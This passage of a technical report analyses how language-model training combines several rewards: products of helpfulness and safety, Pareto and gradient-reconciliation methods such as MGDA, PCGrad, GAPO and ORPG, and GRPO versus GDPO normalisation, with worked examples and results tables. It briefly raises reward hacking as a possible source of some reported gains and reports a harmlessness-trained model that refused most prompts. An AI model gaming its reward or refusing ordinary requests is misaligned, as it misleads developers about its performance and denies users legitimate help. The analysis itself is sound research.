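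Under strict priority, the lower-priority objective matters only when two policies tie on the higher-priority one. A wins if the first objective has priority, B wins if the second does, and C never wins. Reward models give finely graded scores, so exact ties are rare, and in practice the lower-priority reward might have almost no influence.

Non-linear rules are harder to use when an episode has many steps. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the rule takes the minimum of two reward totals. An agent has already collected (5, 0) and can now collect either (4, 4) or (0, 5). The second option is better, because the totals would be (9, 4) and (5, 5). Had the agent collected (3, 3) earlier, the totals would be (7, 7) and (3, 8), and the first option would be better. The right action therefore depends on the past, but a standard value function depends only on the current situation.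 Including the running totals in the description of the situation solves this but makes the problem much larger. The difficulty does not arise when a language model receives its scores once, at the end of a response, because the developer can compute the minimum or the product for each response and train on that number.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's safe-completions training is a case of this. The reward for a response is

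r = h × s

where h is the helpfulness score and s the safety score. Yuan and colleagues give s = 1 to a response that complies fully with the content policy, s = 0 to a severe or definite violation, and values in between to borderline ones. In the serial-killer example, the refusal earns 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the full answer 0.9 × 0 = 0. Doubling the weight on helpfulness reversed the ranking under a sum, but multiplying helpfulness by any positive number leaves the full answer at zero.

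The formula is looser than the stated aim of maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints". A very useful borderline response (h = 1, s = 0.5) earns 0.5, while a fully compliant but less useful one (h = 0.4, s = 1) earns 0.4. Only a safety score of zero works like a prohibition. At scores between zero and one, greater helpfulness can still offset some risk.

The product also gives no credit for safety alone. A refusal with h = 0 earns zero, the same as a dangerous answer with s = 0, so between those two the reward gives the policy no reason to prefer the refusal. OpenAI's broad definition of helpfulness prevents this, because an informative refusal scores well above zero under it. The method depends on that definition at least as much as on the multiplication.

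One of their examples resembles the choice between A, B and C. A user asks for the exact electrical values needed to ignite a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained to either comply or refuse, gave full details when the request sounded neutral and simply refused when the same request sounded malicious. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, withheld the numbers and offered safety standards and a checklist for professional displays. Multiplying the rewards can favour this middle response, which a sum with badly chosen weights can miss.

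Yuan and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training in otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT with four responses to each. The safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained model on "dual-use" prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. This is good evidence for the method as a whole but provides little evidence about multiplication in particular, because the safe-completion model had also learned from example answers in three styles (direct, partial, and refusal with alternatives), and it was compared with a refusal-trained model rather than one trained on a sum of the same two scores.

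### Whether one number is enough

Safe completions reduce two scores to one before training starts. Whether a single number can always do the job is the subject of a longer dispute. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argue as follows:

1. A single reward can express a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives.
2. In a rich environment, maximising even a simple reward takes many abilities. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might need to understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help.
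3. An agent that is good enough at maximising one reward will therefore acquire those abilities, and nobody needs to write a separate objective for each.

They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised formulation whose solutions do not usually carry over to the general problem.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply with an argument of their own:

1. Animals and useful machines have several conflicting objectives.
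2. A single reward must represent either one of these objectives or some combination of them.
3. A linear combination cannot select policies in a concave region of the front, and no single number can express strict priority.
4. An agent with a single reward may therefore fail to maximise what really matters.
5. Goals also change, and an agent that has only ever observed the combined reward has no basis for adapting when they do.

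A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so the multi-objective problem is more general than the single-objective one.

The best defence of Silver and colleagues is that their conclusion hardly depends on their first premise, that rewards can represent all goals. In a footnote, they separate that premise from their own claim, which is that pursuing one such goal can produce intelligence. A pebble collector could become very capable even if no reward could express its designer's preferred balance between pebbles and safety. Evolution arguably supports them too. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution optimises only reproductive fitness and that it produced creatures with separate drives for food, water and company. They answer that an artificial agent would have to modify its own internal structure to repeat this, and that designing the separate objectives directly is more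 practical. These are engineering objections, and they don't rule out that a single reward could produce such an agent.

Vamplew and colleagues have the stronger case on what rewards can express, although it needs some qualification. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank all policies by their average returns on several objectives. They prove that a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce such a ranking only if the rule is a linear weighting. Such a reward cannot reproduce rules based on strict priority, the minimum or thresholds, except in degenerate cases. The full ranking matters because training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to order the imperfect ones correctly.

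If the aim is only to make one chosen policy optimal, there is always a reward that does so. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one that gives +1 when the agent takes the action the policy would take and −1 otherwise. But a developer who can write down that reward already knows the right action in every situation and has little need for training.

Silver and colleagues can also reply that their framework lets the reward depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward at the end of each episode could then be the minimum or the product, which would favour C. But no reward can represent someone who judges by averages and prefers the coin to both A and B, because the coin's expected reward is always halfway between those of A and B and so can't exceed both.

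*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) shows that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) lists these as completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and temporal indifference. Preferring a coin flip between two equally good policies to either policy violates independence. Giving one objective strict priority over another violates continuity, which requires that a small enough chance of losing something important be worth taking for a smaller gain. Completeness requires that any two outcomes be comparable, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that using a reward means accepting this requirement.

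People can have good reasons to violate independence. Brennan and colleagues describe a population of identical agents in which only those that take the rewarded action get copied. The environment rewards every agent for finishing the task in 80% of generations and for good conduct in the other 20%. If all the agents always choose the task, each succeeds 80% of the time, but the whole population disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% choose the task and 20% choose conduct, although each agent then succeeds only 68% of the time. Someone deploying thousands of copies of one model could face a similar shared risk and prefer a mixture to either action alone.

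The dispute is narrower than the two titles suggest. Roijers and colleagues, whose survey shares three authors with the reply to Silver, agree that somebody must eventually collapse the list of scores into a single utility, if only in their own head, in order to choose a policy. The remaining question is whether to do this before or after training. Doing it before takes only one training run, but it requires the developer to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which Roijers and colleagues argue is much harder for people than choosing between actual alternatives. A transport planner may be unable to put a price on a view that a new railway would spoil, yet have no trouble choosing between two finished plans. Developers who train on a sum can still record the separate scores to see which objective lost out, but they usually have to train again to get a different balance.

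## Pareto methods and the reconciling of gradients

One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Policies that no other policy dominates are Pareto-optimal, and together they form the Pareto front. Some Pareto methods produce several policies, which a developer needs in order to choose a balance between objectives after training. Others try to bring a single policy closer to the front.

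Algorithms cannot compare a language model with every other possible setting of its parameters, so they test a weaker, local condition. A policy is Pareto stationary if, judging by the objectives' gradients, no direction in parameter space raises all the objectives at once. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, point out that every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto stationary but the reverse may not hold.

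The camera on its sliding mount shows that a Pareto-stationary point need not be Pareto optimal. The two rewards were −a² for the mount and −(a + b)² for the picture. Suppose the mount is on its mark (a = 0) and the camera's own offset is b = −2. The first reward is at its maximum and its gradient is zero, so no direction raises both rewards and the point is stationary. But moving b to zero would raise the second reward from −4 to 0 without lowering the first.

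A policy can also be almost stationary because it nearly always gives the same response. Suppose it chooses between a response that scores (1, 1) and one that scores (0, 0), with the thermostat's formula giving the probability of the better one. At θ = −10 it picks the better response about once in 22,000 attempts. Both gradients are then about 0.00005, so training barely changes the policy, even though its scores are almost the worst possible.

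### Producing a set of policies

The simplest way to get a set of policies is a weight sweep, which takes one training run for each weighting. A conditioned policy takes the desired weights as an input, so a single run can cover many trade-offs. He and Maghsudi describe a conditioned language model as promising but hard to scale to billions of parameters. Model averaging, also called "rewarded soups", trains one model per reward and blends their parameters in whatever proportion a user wants.

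Averaging parameters takes little compute, since two training runs give any number of blends, but the averaged model may not behave like an average of the originals. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by a and then by b. One specialist has a = b = 2 and another has a = b = −2, so both multiply the input by 4. Their average has a = b = 0 and always outputs zero. Specialists that start from the same model usually have parameters closer together than these, which is probably why the method works at all.

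Jiang and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for factual faithfulness. They compared sets of policies by hypervolume, the area of the region that a set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. Averaging scored 0.75, an evenly spaced weight sweep 3.76 and their own choice of weights 4.03. Li and colleagues likewise found that a weight sweep for helpfulness and harmlessness completely dominated the averaged models. But averaging scored higher than the evenly spaced sweep, 0.0031 to 0.0018, when Jiang and colleagues tested both on Deep Sea Treasure, a small problem where an agent trades treasure against travel time. The sweep's policies had bunched together in parts of the front.

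*DeepMTL2R* (2026), a software library with 21 algorithms for training on several tasks, separates methods that search for the Pareto front from methods that only improve the training of one model. The second group changes how the tasks' gradients are combined at each update.

### One pair of gradients, five updates

Suppose the gradients of two objectives at the current policy are

g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1)

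The gradients g₁ and g₂ have an inner product of −3, so they conflict. To first order, an update d changes objective 1 by g₁ · d and objective 2 by g₂ · d, each multiplied by the step size. The table gives the result for five rules.

| Rule | Update | Weights on g₁ and g₂ | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | 1 and 1 | +6 | −1 |
| Symmetric projection (PCGrad) | (1.5, 2.5) | 1.33 and 2.5 | +4.5 | +1 |
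| Projection, objective 1 first | (3, 1) | 1.33 and 1 | +9 | −2 |
| Minimum norm (MGDA) | (0.18, 0.71) | 0.29 and 0.71 | +0.53 | +0.53 |
| Rescaled minimum norm (GAPO) | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.17 and 0.35 | +0.44 | +0.21 |

The plain sum harms objective 2 because g₁ is the longer gradient. PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g₁ − (−3/2) g₂ = (1.5, 1.5)

g₂ − (−3/9) g₁ = (0, 1)

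The sum of the two results is (1.5, 2.5), which helps both objectives. With two objectives, this update never harms either to first order. With three or more, PCGrad projects each gradient several times in random order, and a later projection can undo an earlier one.

A developer who cares more about objective 1 can leave g₁ alone and project only g₂. The update is then (3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1). This protects objective 1 completely but harms objective 2 twice as much as the plain sum did. The word "projection" can mislead here, because removing the conflicting part of g₂ does not stop g₁ from harming objective 2. *CORD* (2026) uses one-sided projection to combine a reward gradient with a gradient for imitating a teacher model, and lets the designer choose which of the two to protect.

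MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, uses the shortest weighted average of g₁ and g₂ as its update. Here the weights are 5/17 and 12/17, which give (0.18, 0.71). Unless all the weight falls on one gradient, the update improves both objectives by the same amount. If the shortest average is zero, the policy is stationary and training stops. The progress in the table looks slow mainly because the update is short, and a larger step size would make up for some of that. Among all updates of a given length, one in this direction gives the largest gain to whichever objective gains less.

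All five updates are weighted sums of the original gradients, as the third column shows. *MAdam* (2026) points out that MGDA and PCGrad are, in general, linear scalarisation with weights recalculated from the gradients at every step. Any advantage they have over fixed weights must come from the recalculation.

These methods ensure gains only for a small enough step along the true gradients. Training uses noisy gradient estimates and finite steps, and it often adds a KL penalty after reconciling them. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which applies PCGrad to rewards for an agent's reasoning and actions, warns that projection does not guarantee steady improvement or keep later gradients from conflicting.

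### GAPO and PAMA

MGDA's equal progress is a drawback when one objective has little left to gain. Suppose the gradients are (0.1, 0) and (0, 1), so that objective 1 is nearly finished and objective 2 is not. The gradients don't conflict, and following their plain sum would give gains of 0.01 and 1. The minimum-norm rule puts 99% of the weight on the nearly finished objective, so both gains are about 0.01.

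GAPO, by Li and colleagues, divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p, then finds the shortest weighted average of the results. Each objective then improves in proportion to its gradient's length raised to the same power. In this example, p = 1 gives gains of 0.05 and 0.5. With only two objectives and p = 1, the shortest average always weights the rescaled gradients equally, so GAPO simply scales the gradients to the same length and averages them.

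Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness. On one test set, the starting model scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness. MGDA raised these scores to 7.34 and 5.94, and GAPO with p = 1 raised them to 7.48 and 7.92. Training for harmlessness alone raised that score to 13.05 but lowered helpfulness to −7.21, because the model refused most prompts. The test scores came from the same reward models used in training, but GAPO also did better in a separate comparison judged by GPT-4o. To save memory, the team calculated the gradients only for the last layer, so the guarantee of mutual improvement does not strictly cover the rest of the network.

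PAMA, from He and Maghsudi, avoids separate gradients altogether. Its derivation runs as follows:

1. Replace every negative advantage with zero, so that training only reinforces responses and never directly discourages them.
2. Write each objective's gradient as its advantage multiplied by a factor that all the objectives share.
3. Instead of minimising the length of the combined gradient, minimise an upper bound on it, which depends only on the weighted average of the advantages.
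4. Solve this problem directly. The answer is the point closest to zero in the range from the smallest advantage to the largest.

After step 1, that point is the smallest advantage. A response with advantages of 2 and 0.5 counts as 0.5, and a response with advantages of 1 and −0.8 counts as zero. PAMA therefore resembles taking the minimum of two rewards, but with advantages in place of rewards. For 10 objectives and 10 billion parameters, He and Maghsudi estimate that PAMA replaces about 10¹² operations with 10. That comparison covers only calculating the weights, since the policy still needs an ordinary gradient update afterwards.

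The PAMA paper proves that its method converges to a Pareto stationary point, which it describes as a point where no objective can improve without a loss on another. The camera example shows that this description is too strong. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for humour and long responses, PAMA improved both rewards, the weighted sum mostly improved length, and a variant of MGDA that uses less compute lowered both. But the comparison used one fixed weighting, and a sweep might have found a better one, so the experiments leave open whether PAMA outperforms a well-tuned weighted sum.

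### ORPG

Fang and colleagues ran the most informative recent experiment, because they tested the parts of their method separately. ORPG (Objective-wise Reconciled Policy Gradient) calculates a separate clipped loss and full gradient for each reward. If the two gradients conflict, ORPG projects them. The projection is symmetric for helpfulness and safety, but puts correctness first for mathematics. If the gradients agree, ORPG adjusts how much each contributes before adding them, whereas PCGrad just adds them.

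Suppose the gradients are (4, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with lengths 4 and 1. They agree, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The adjustment has three steps:

1. Build a reference direction by replacing each length with its square root, so the ratio of lengths falls from 4:1 to 2:1. The reference points along (2.6, 0.8), and ORPG stretches it to the length of the plain sum, (4.6, 0.8).
2. Mix the reference with the plain sum. The reference's share is 0.25 times the cosine similarity, which is 15% here.
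3. Rescale the mixture to the length of the plain sum.

The final update is about (4.58, 0.89). It points roughly one degree away from the plain sum and gives the weaker objective about 2% more progress.

In the helpfulness and safety experiment, the team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and tested it on about 17,000 prompts from three datasets. They compared ORPG with GRPO and with two methods that combine advantages, GDPO and GD2PO. The first three rows below are versions of ORPG with parts removed.

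| Method | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate gradients, plain sum | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| With projection only | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| With balancing only | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| Full ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| GD2PO | 5.17 | 6.46 |

Most of the improvement came from balancing gradients that already agreed. The training logs help explain why projection added so little. In the full method, the gradients never conflicted during the first 66 steps and conflicted in 19% of updates after that. In the two versions without balancing, they never conflicted. Projection therefore had nothing to act on there, so the first two rows are in effect the same algorithm run twice, and the difference between them is due to chance.

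Gradient conflict appeared only in the two versions that reached the highest scores. This is expected near the Pareto front, where few changes still improve both objectives. A developer who sees no conflict may have a policy with plenty of room to improve on both.

The size of the gain is harder to explain, because the balancing rule turns each update only slightly. Small turns can add up over a run, but some of the gain could also be reward hacking, since the experiment used the same reward models for training and evaluation and had no KL penalty. Another reason for caution is that usefulness scores varied surprisingly little across the three runs of the full method, given that the models sample their responses at random. The standard deviation was 0.0004, against 0.07 for the plain sum.

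In mathematics, ORPG's accuracy was 66.7%, six points above GRPO's. The gap was largest on AIME-24, where ORPG scored 56.4% and GRPO 42.2%. But simply adding the separate gradients, without balancing or projection, gave 66.0%, with shorter responses (2,400 tokens against ORPG's 2,554) and a slightly higher hypervolume. ORPG's accuracy ranged from 65.4% to 66.7% across five combinations of the balancing rule's two parameters, and three of the five scored below the plain sum.

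Most of the six points must therefore come from something the plain-sum version shares with ORPG, possibly the way both reward length. If GRPO adds the correctness and length rewards, each worth one point, a short wrong answer ties with a long right one. ORPG and its variants compared lengths only among correct answers, so a wrong answer got no reward for being short. This rule has little to do with gradients, and a developer could build it into an ordinary combined reward.

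When responses were cut off at 2,048 tokens, GD2PO was more accurate than ORPG (52.3% against 47.0%). A user with a tight token budget would therefore have reason to prefer GD2PO, despite its lower headline accuracy.

### Protecting a robot's main task

Reward functions for robots often have ten or more terms, and some matter much more than others. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) divides the terms into tasks, such as moving at the right speed, and regularisers, such as penalties for high torque. Its method, GCR-PPO, gives each term its own value estimate and gradient. When a regulariser conflicts with a task, the method projects only the regulariser's gradient. When two tasks or two regularisers conflict, it projects both gradients.

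Across 13 standard simulated tasks, GCR-PPO earned more reward than ordinary PPO on ten, with an average gain of 4.6% over all 13. The gains tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicting pairs of terms (a rank correlation of 0.74). But most of the average came from two tasks, a humanoid learning to run (19%) and a two-legged robot called Digit (34%). The other 11 gained about 0.6% on average, and GCR-PPO did significantly worse than PPO on one four-legged walking task.

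The team then added objectives to two humanoid tasks, such as a particular stride length or hip height. GCR-PPO beat PPO by 80% on running and 3% on throwing. When it used symmetric projection for every conflict instead of giving some objectives priority, the gain on running fell to 31% and throwing became 65% worse than with PPO. But on the 13 standard tasks, the symmetric version did just as well.

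These scores are totals of the same reward terms that PPO maximises directly. If PPO had found the best policy for its own weighted sum, no other method could have beaten it on that measure. Where another method did beat it, PPO's training must have got stuck, and Munn and colleagues report that PPO often settled on a policy that satisfied one term and neglected the others. Here changing the gradients helped find a good policy, a separate benefit from reaching trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot. It also increased training time by up to 54%.

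### Against a well-tuned weighted sum

Claims that methods that reconcile gradients beat weighted sums have a history of failing under closer testing. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared MGDA, PCGrad and several related methods with a plain sum on image classification and reinforcement learning. The plain sum used standard techniques from single-task training, such as early stopping and dropout. None of the specialised methods consistently beat it. They also take more compute, because they need a separate gradient for each task, while the sum needs only one.

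Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights instead. They trained translation models from English into French and Chinese, which they chose because they expected strong interference between the two, and varied French's share of the training examples from 10% to 90%. Every specialised method landed on the front that this sweep traced, because in most runs the weights it recalculated at every step hardly changed and so behaved like fixed weights.

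Xin and colleagues also found two ways earlier comparisons could have gone wrong. Trying only three learning rates produced six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed, so a small gain over a lightly tuned baseline meant little. Calculating separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5, and spending the same time on a model with four times as many layers improved both languages.

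The two critiques explain the earlier results differently. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods mostly reduce overfitting, while Xin and colleagues argue that the methods pick different points on the same Pareto front. In one experiment with French and a much smaller Romanian dataset, a fixed 30/70 split beat every specialised method on both languages. This counts against the overfitting explanation, at least in that case.

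Neither critique settles the question for reward conflicts. Translation models train on fixed data, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy produces its own. An early update that neglects one reward can therefore prevent the policy from ever trying the behaviour that would have earned it. The robot results fit this account. Kurin and colleagues did test reinforcement learning, but they trained one policy on several separate tasks rather than on competing rewards for the same behaviour.

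The newer results are a partial reply:

- In language models, Li and colleagues come closest to a fair test. They ran a version of GAPO and a weighted sum at four weightings each. GAPO did better at the two balanced weightings and the weighted sum did slightly better at the two lopsided ones.
- Fang and colleagues kept both reward weights at 1 throughout, so they did not test whether a different fixed weighting would match ORPG.
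- The standard robot tasks came with rewards that engineers had already tuned for PPO, and most gains there were small. The largest gains came on running with new, untuned objectives, which is the pattern the critics would predict.
- *SAW* (2026) compared three weighting rules for language models. The correctness reward finished at similar values under all three, and the main difference was how soon the format reward levelled off.
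- *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) reports beating earlier methods on several benchmarks, but its weighted-sum baseline is the plain average of the losses rather than a tuned sum.

No paper in this group has shown that recalculated weights reach trade-offs that a thorough sweep would miss. There is better evidence that they can help a developer avoid a bad set of weights. That may be reason enough to use them, because a thorough sweep is often impossible. Trying five values for each of ten reward terms would take almost ten million training runs. *AutoScale* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, comparing 19 sets of fixed weights on gradient balance, conflict and stability to learn what the successful ones have in common.

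### Where the trade-off gets decided

Even a method that always reached the front would have to stop somewhere on it, and with MGDA and PCGrad the stopping point depends on the starting model rather than on anyone's choice. In the earlier example, an answer of x hundred words earns rewards of −(x − 2)² for completeness and −x² for brevity, so every length from zero to 200 words is on the front. If training starts at 500 words, both methods shorten the answer to about 200 words and stop, because below that length the gradients point in opposite directions and the update is zero. If training starts at 100 words, neither method changes the length. A weighted sum with equal weights ends at 100 words from either start.

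MGDA's result also depends on the units of each reward. In the example with g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), MGDA helped both objectives equally. If the developer measures the second reward on a scale ten times as large, g₂ becomes (−10, 10). MGDA again gives equal gains on the new scale, but in the original units objective 1 now gains ten times as much as objective 2. GAPO with p = 1 removes this dependence by giving the gradients equal length, but choosing equal length is also a decision about how much each objective should count. It would give the gradient of a reward for tidy formatting the same length as that of a reward for not helping someone build a bomb.

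Methods that accept a preference require the developer to decide how much each objective matters. Li and colleagues' second version of GAPO multiplies the equal-length gradients by weights that the user supplies. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the update in the running example is (0.66, 0.14), which harms objective 2, so a strong enough preference removes the guarantee that both objectives improve. Fang and colleagues themselves chose to put correctness before brevity, and Munn and colleagues chose which terms to treat as tasks and which as regularisers.

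Comparing the methods requires the same judgement. Xin and colleagues ranked three of them on the translation results. MGDA ranked above PCGrad when French had 90% of the weight, but below it when both languages had equal weight.

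## How merging rewards can destroy the training signal

Training may not follow the weights a developer has chosen for two rewards. When the score is a sum of several rewards, GRPO's normalisation within the group can remove differences the developer wanted the policy to learn from. Some failures that look like a conflict between objectives come from this step, even though the objectives are compatible.

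### Two rewards and two rollouts

In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA illustrate the problem with two responses to one prompt and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Suppose one response earns neither reward. If the other earns one of them, the totals are 0 and 1. If it earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in either case, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. (This standard deviation divides by n − 1. The examples elsewhere in this report divide by n, which would give −1 and +1.)

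GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. When two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, they tie on one reward, which contributes nothing, and the other gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. When the totals are 0 and 2, both rewards contribute, and the advantages are −1.41 and +1.41. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

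With only two responses, GRPO and GDPO reinforce the same one, and GRPO loses only information about how much the prompt should count relative to others. Liu and colleagues argue that larger groups can lose more. In their example, three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and the model learns nothing from the group under GRPO. With equal weights, it learns nothing under GDPO either, because the two rewards' advantages are exact opposites and cancel when added. The paper's claim that GDPO would give non-zero advantages is true only before that addition.

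Adding rewards does more damage when two of them are almost exact opposites. Suppose two of four responses are right but long, and score (1, 0) for correctness and brevity. The other two are wrong but short, and score (0, 1) and (0, 0.9) because one is slightly longer. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9. GRPO gives the first three responses an advantage of +0.58 and the last one −1.73. A tenth of a point on brevity determines the whole update, which is as large as if the last response had failed completely. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the variance of a sum includes the covariances between the rewards, so rewards that move in opposite directions shrink the standard deviation GRPO divides by and enlarge the advantages. GDPO's sums for the same four responses are all between −0.11 and +0.11, which better reflects how close the totals are.

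### A penalty that lost its size

The clearest evidence that this can ruin a training run comes from work on confidence targets. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained language models to follow a target p that the user writes in the prompt. The model should answer if its chance of being right is above p and abstain otherwise. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns

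−p / (1 − p)

A model that is right with probability q then earns (q − p)/(1 − p) on average by answering, which is positive exactly when q is above p. The penalty is 0.11 at a target of 0.1, 9 at a target of 0.9 and 99 at a target of 0.99.

An earlier project had used these rewards with GRPO, and its model made errors at about the same rate whatever the target. Its researchers blamed noise from training on many targets at once, while others argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk. He et al. found a simpler cause in GRPO's division of rewards by their standard deviation. Most groups contained only one or two distinct reward values, and with two values this division removes the size of the gap between them. If two of four responses are wrong and two abstain, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether the target is 0.1 or 0.9, although the penalty for a wrong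 answer is 81 times as large at 0.9.

Removing the division restores the difference but creates a new problem. The advantages in that group become about ±0.06 at a target of 0.1 and ±4.5 at 0.9. All the targets train the same parameters, so groups with high targets can dominate the gradient, and their number and make-up vary from batch to batch. To control this, He and colleagues multiplied every reward at target p by

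(1 − p)^b

This factor is positive, so it doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. With b = 0, which gives the original penalty, the model's abstention rate fluctuated sharply during training. With b = 1, no penalty exceeds 1, but the model did not learn to distinguish between the targets. The team therefore raised b gradually from 0 to 1. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

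The model's 81% accuracy was still short of the 90% target, but the model now responded to the target, which it had not done under GRPO. When the team restored the division, the abstention rates for different targets became nearly the same again. The targets did not conflict with each other, since each prompt states only one.

### Domination by the larger scale

Rewards for the same response can also differ in scale. In NVIDIA's tool-calling task, the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of three methods and tested the resulting models on a public benchmark of tool calls.

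| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

When GRPO's advantages were not divided by the standard deviation, the model never learned the required format, even though its correctness reward during training rose about as high as it did with GDPO. This is probably because the correctness reward has a larger scale than the format reward. Dividing by the standard deviation had partly reduced the effect of this difference. For example, if all the responses in a group tie on correctness and half have the right format, GRPO gives them advantages of ±1, the same as in a group where half score 3 for correctness and half score −3. Without the division, the advantages are ±0.5 in the first group and ±3 in the second.

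When both rewards vary within a group, GRPO adds them on their original scales, so correctness mostly determines the ranking. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already pointed out that GRPO favours rewards with high variance and that this invites reward hacking. In *SAW*, which trained on the same kind of tool-calling data with equal weights, the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward was still changing. GDPO puts both rewards on the same scale, which in effect raises the weight on format. Its lead over GRPO in the table could therefore come partly from better weighting and partly from finer distinctions between responses. Giving format a larger weight under GRPO might have produced some of the same improvement.

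### When one reward is much easier to earn

NVIDIA's mathematics experiment gave one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Both rewards were 0 or 1, so a difference in scale cannot explain the results. The policy generated 16 responses per problem and trained for 500 steps. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO. Under GRPO, it began to decline again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses grew sharply.

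Accuracy on the AIME competition problems was lower after training in every case. The figures in brackets are the share of responses over the limit.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

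GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and kept more responses within the length limit. On easier benchmarks, both methods often improved on the untrained model. We would expect this if the hardest problems need long solutions, so part of the loss on AIME probably reflects a real trade-off between accuracy and length that no normalisation method could remove.

Liu and colleagues attribute GRPO's late decline to the information lost in merging the rewards. That explanation is doubtful, because nearly all responses were within the length limit by then. If every response in a group earns the length reward, that reward contributes nothing to either method's advantages, and GRPO and GDPO differ only in the rescaling across the batch. Apart from that rescaling, they treat a group differently only when some of its responses are too long. GDPO penalises a rare overlong response more heavily, which could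 explain why its longest responses kept getting shorter but doesn't obviously explain why GRPO's correctness fell.

Lowering the weight on length had surprisingly little effect on how often responses exceeded the limit until the weight reached 0.25. With the 7-billion-parameter model and GRPO, 2.1% of AIME responses exceeded the limit at a weight of 1, 2.5% at 0.75, 2.3% at 0.5 and 4.9% at 0.25. With GDPO, the figures at the same weights were 0.2%, 1.5%, 0.8% and 3.9%. Accuracy rose slightly as the weight fell, from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 54.7% with GDPO.

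One likely reason is that the length reward is often the only one that differs between attempts. If all 16 attempts at a hard problem are wrong, they get the same correctness reward, so the length reward alone determines the direction of the update, whatever its weight. The policy then learns to write less on the problems that most need long reasoning. Reducing the weight also makes little difference if the policy can shorten most answers without getting them wrong.

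### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Changing the reward was the more effective remedy. In the conditioned version, a response earns the length reward only if it is correct. A wrong answer then gets a total of 0 however short it is, a long correct answer gets 1, and a short correct answer gets 2. If all the attempts at a problem are wrong, every reward is 0 and training no longer pushes the policy to shorten them.

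The next table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the share of overlong responses in brackets. The untrained model scored 68.0% (54.2%).

| Length reward | Weight | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any short response | 1 | 68.3% (0.9%) | 68.8% (0.2%) |
| For any short response | 0.25 | 68.8% (2.1%) | 69.3% (1.6%) |
| Only if correct | 1 | 68.3% (10.7%) | 70.4% (4.9%) |
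| Only if correct | 0.25 | 70.6% (20.2%) | 71.2% (13.8%) |

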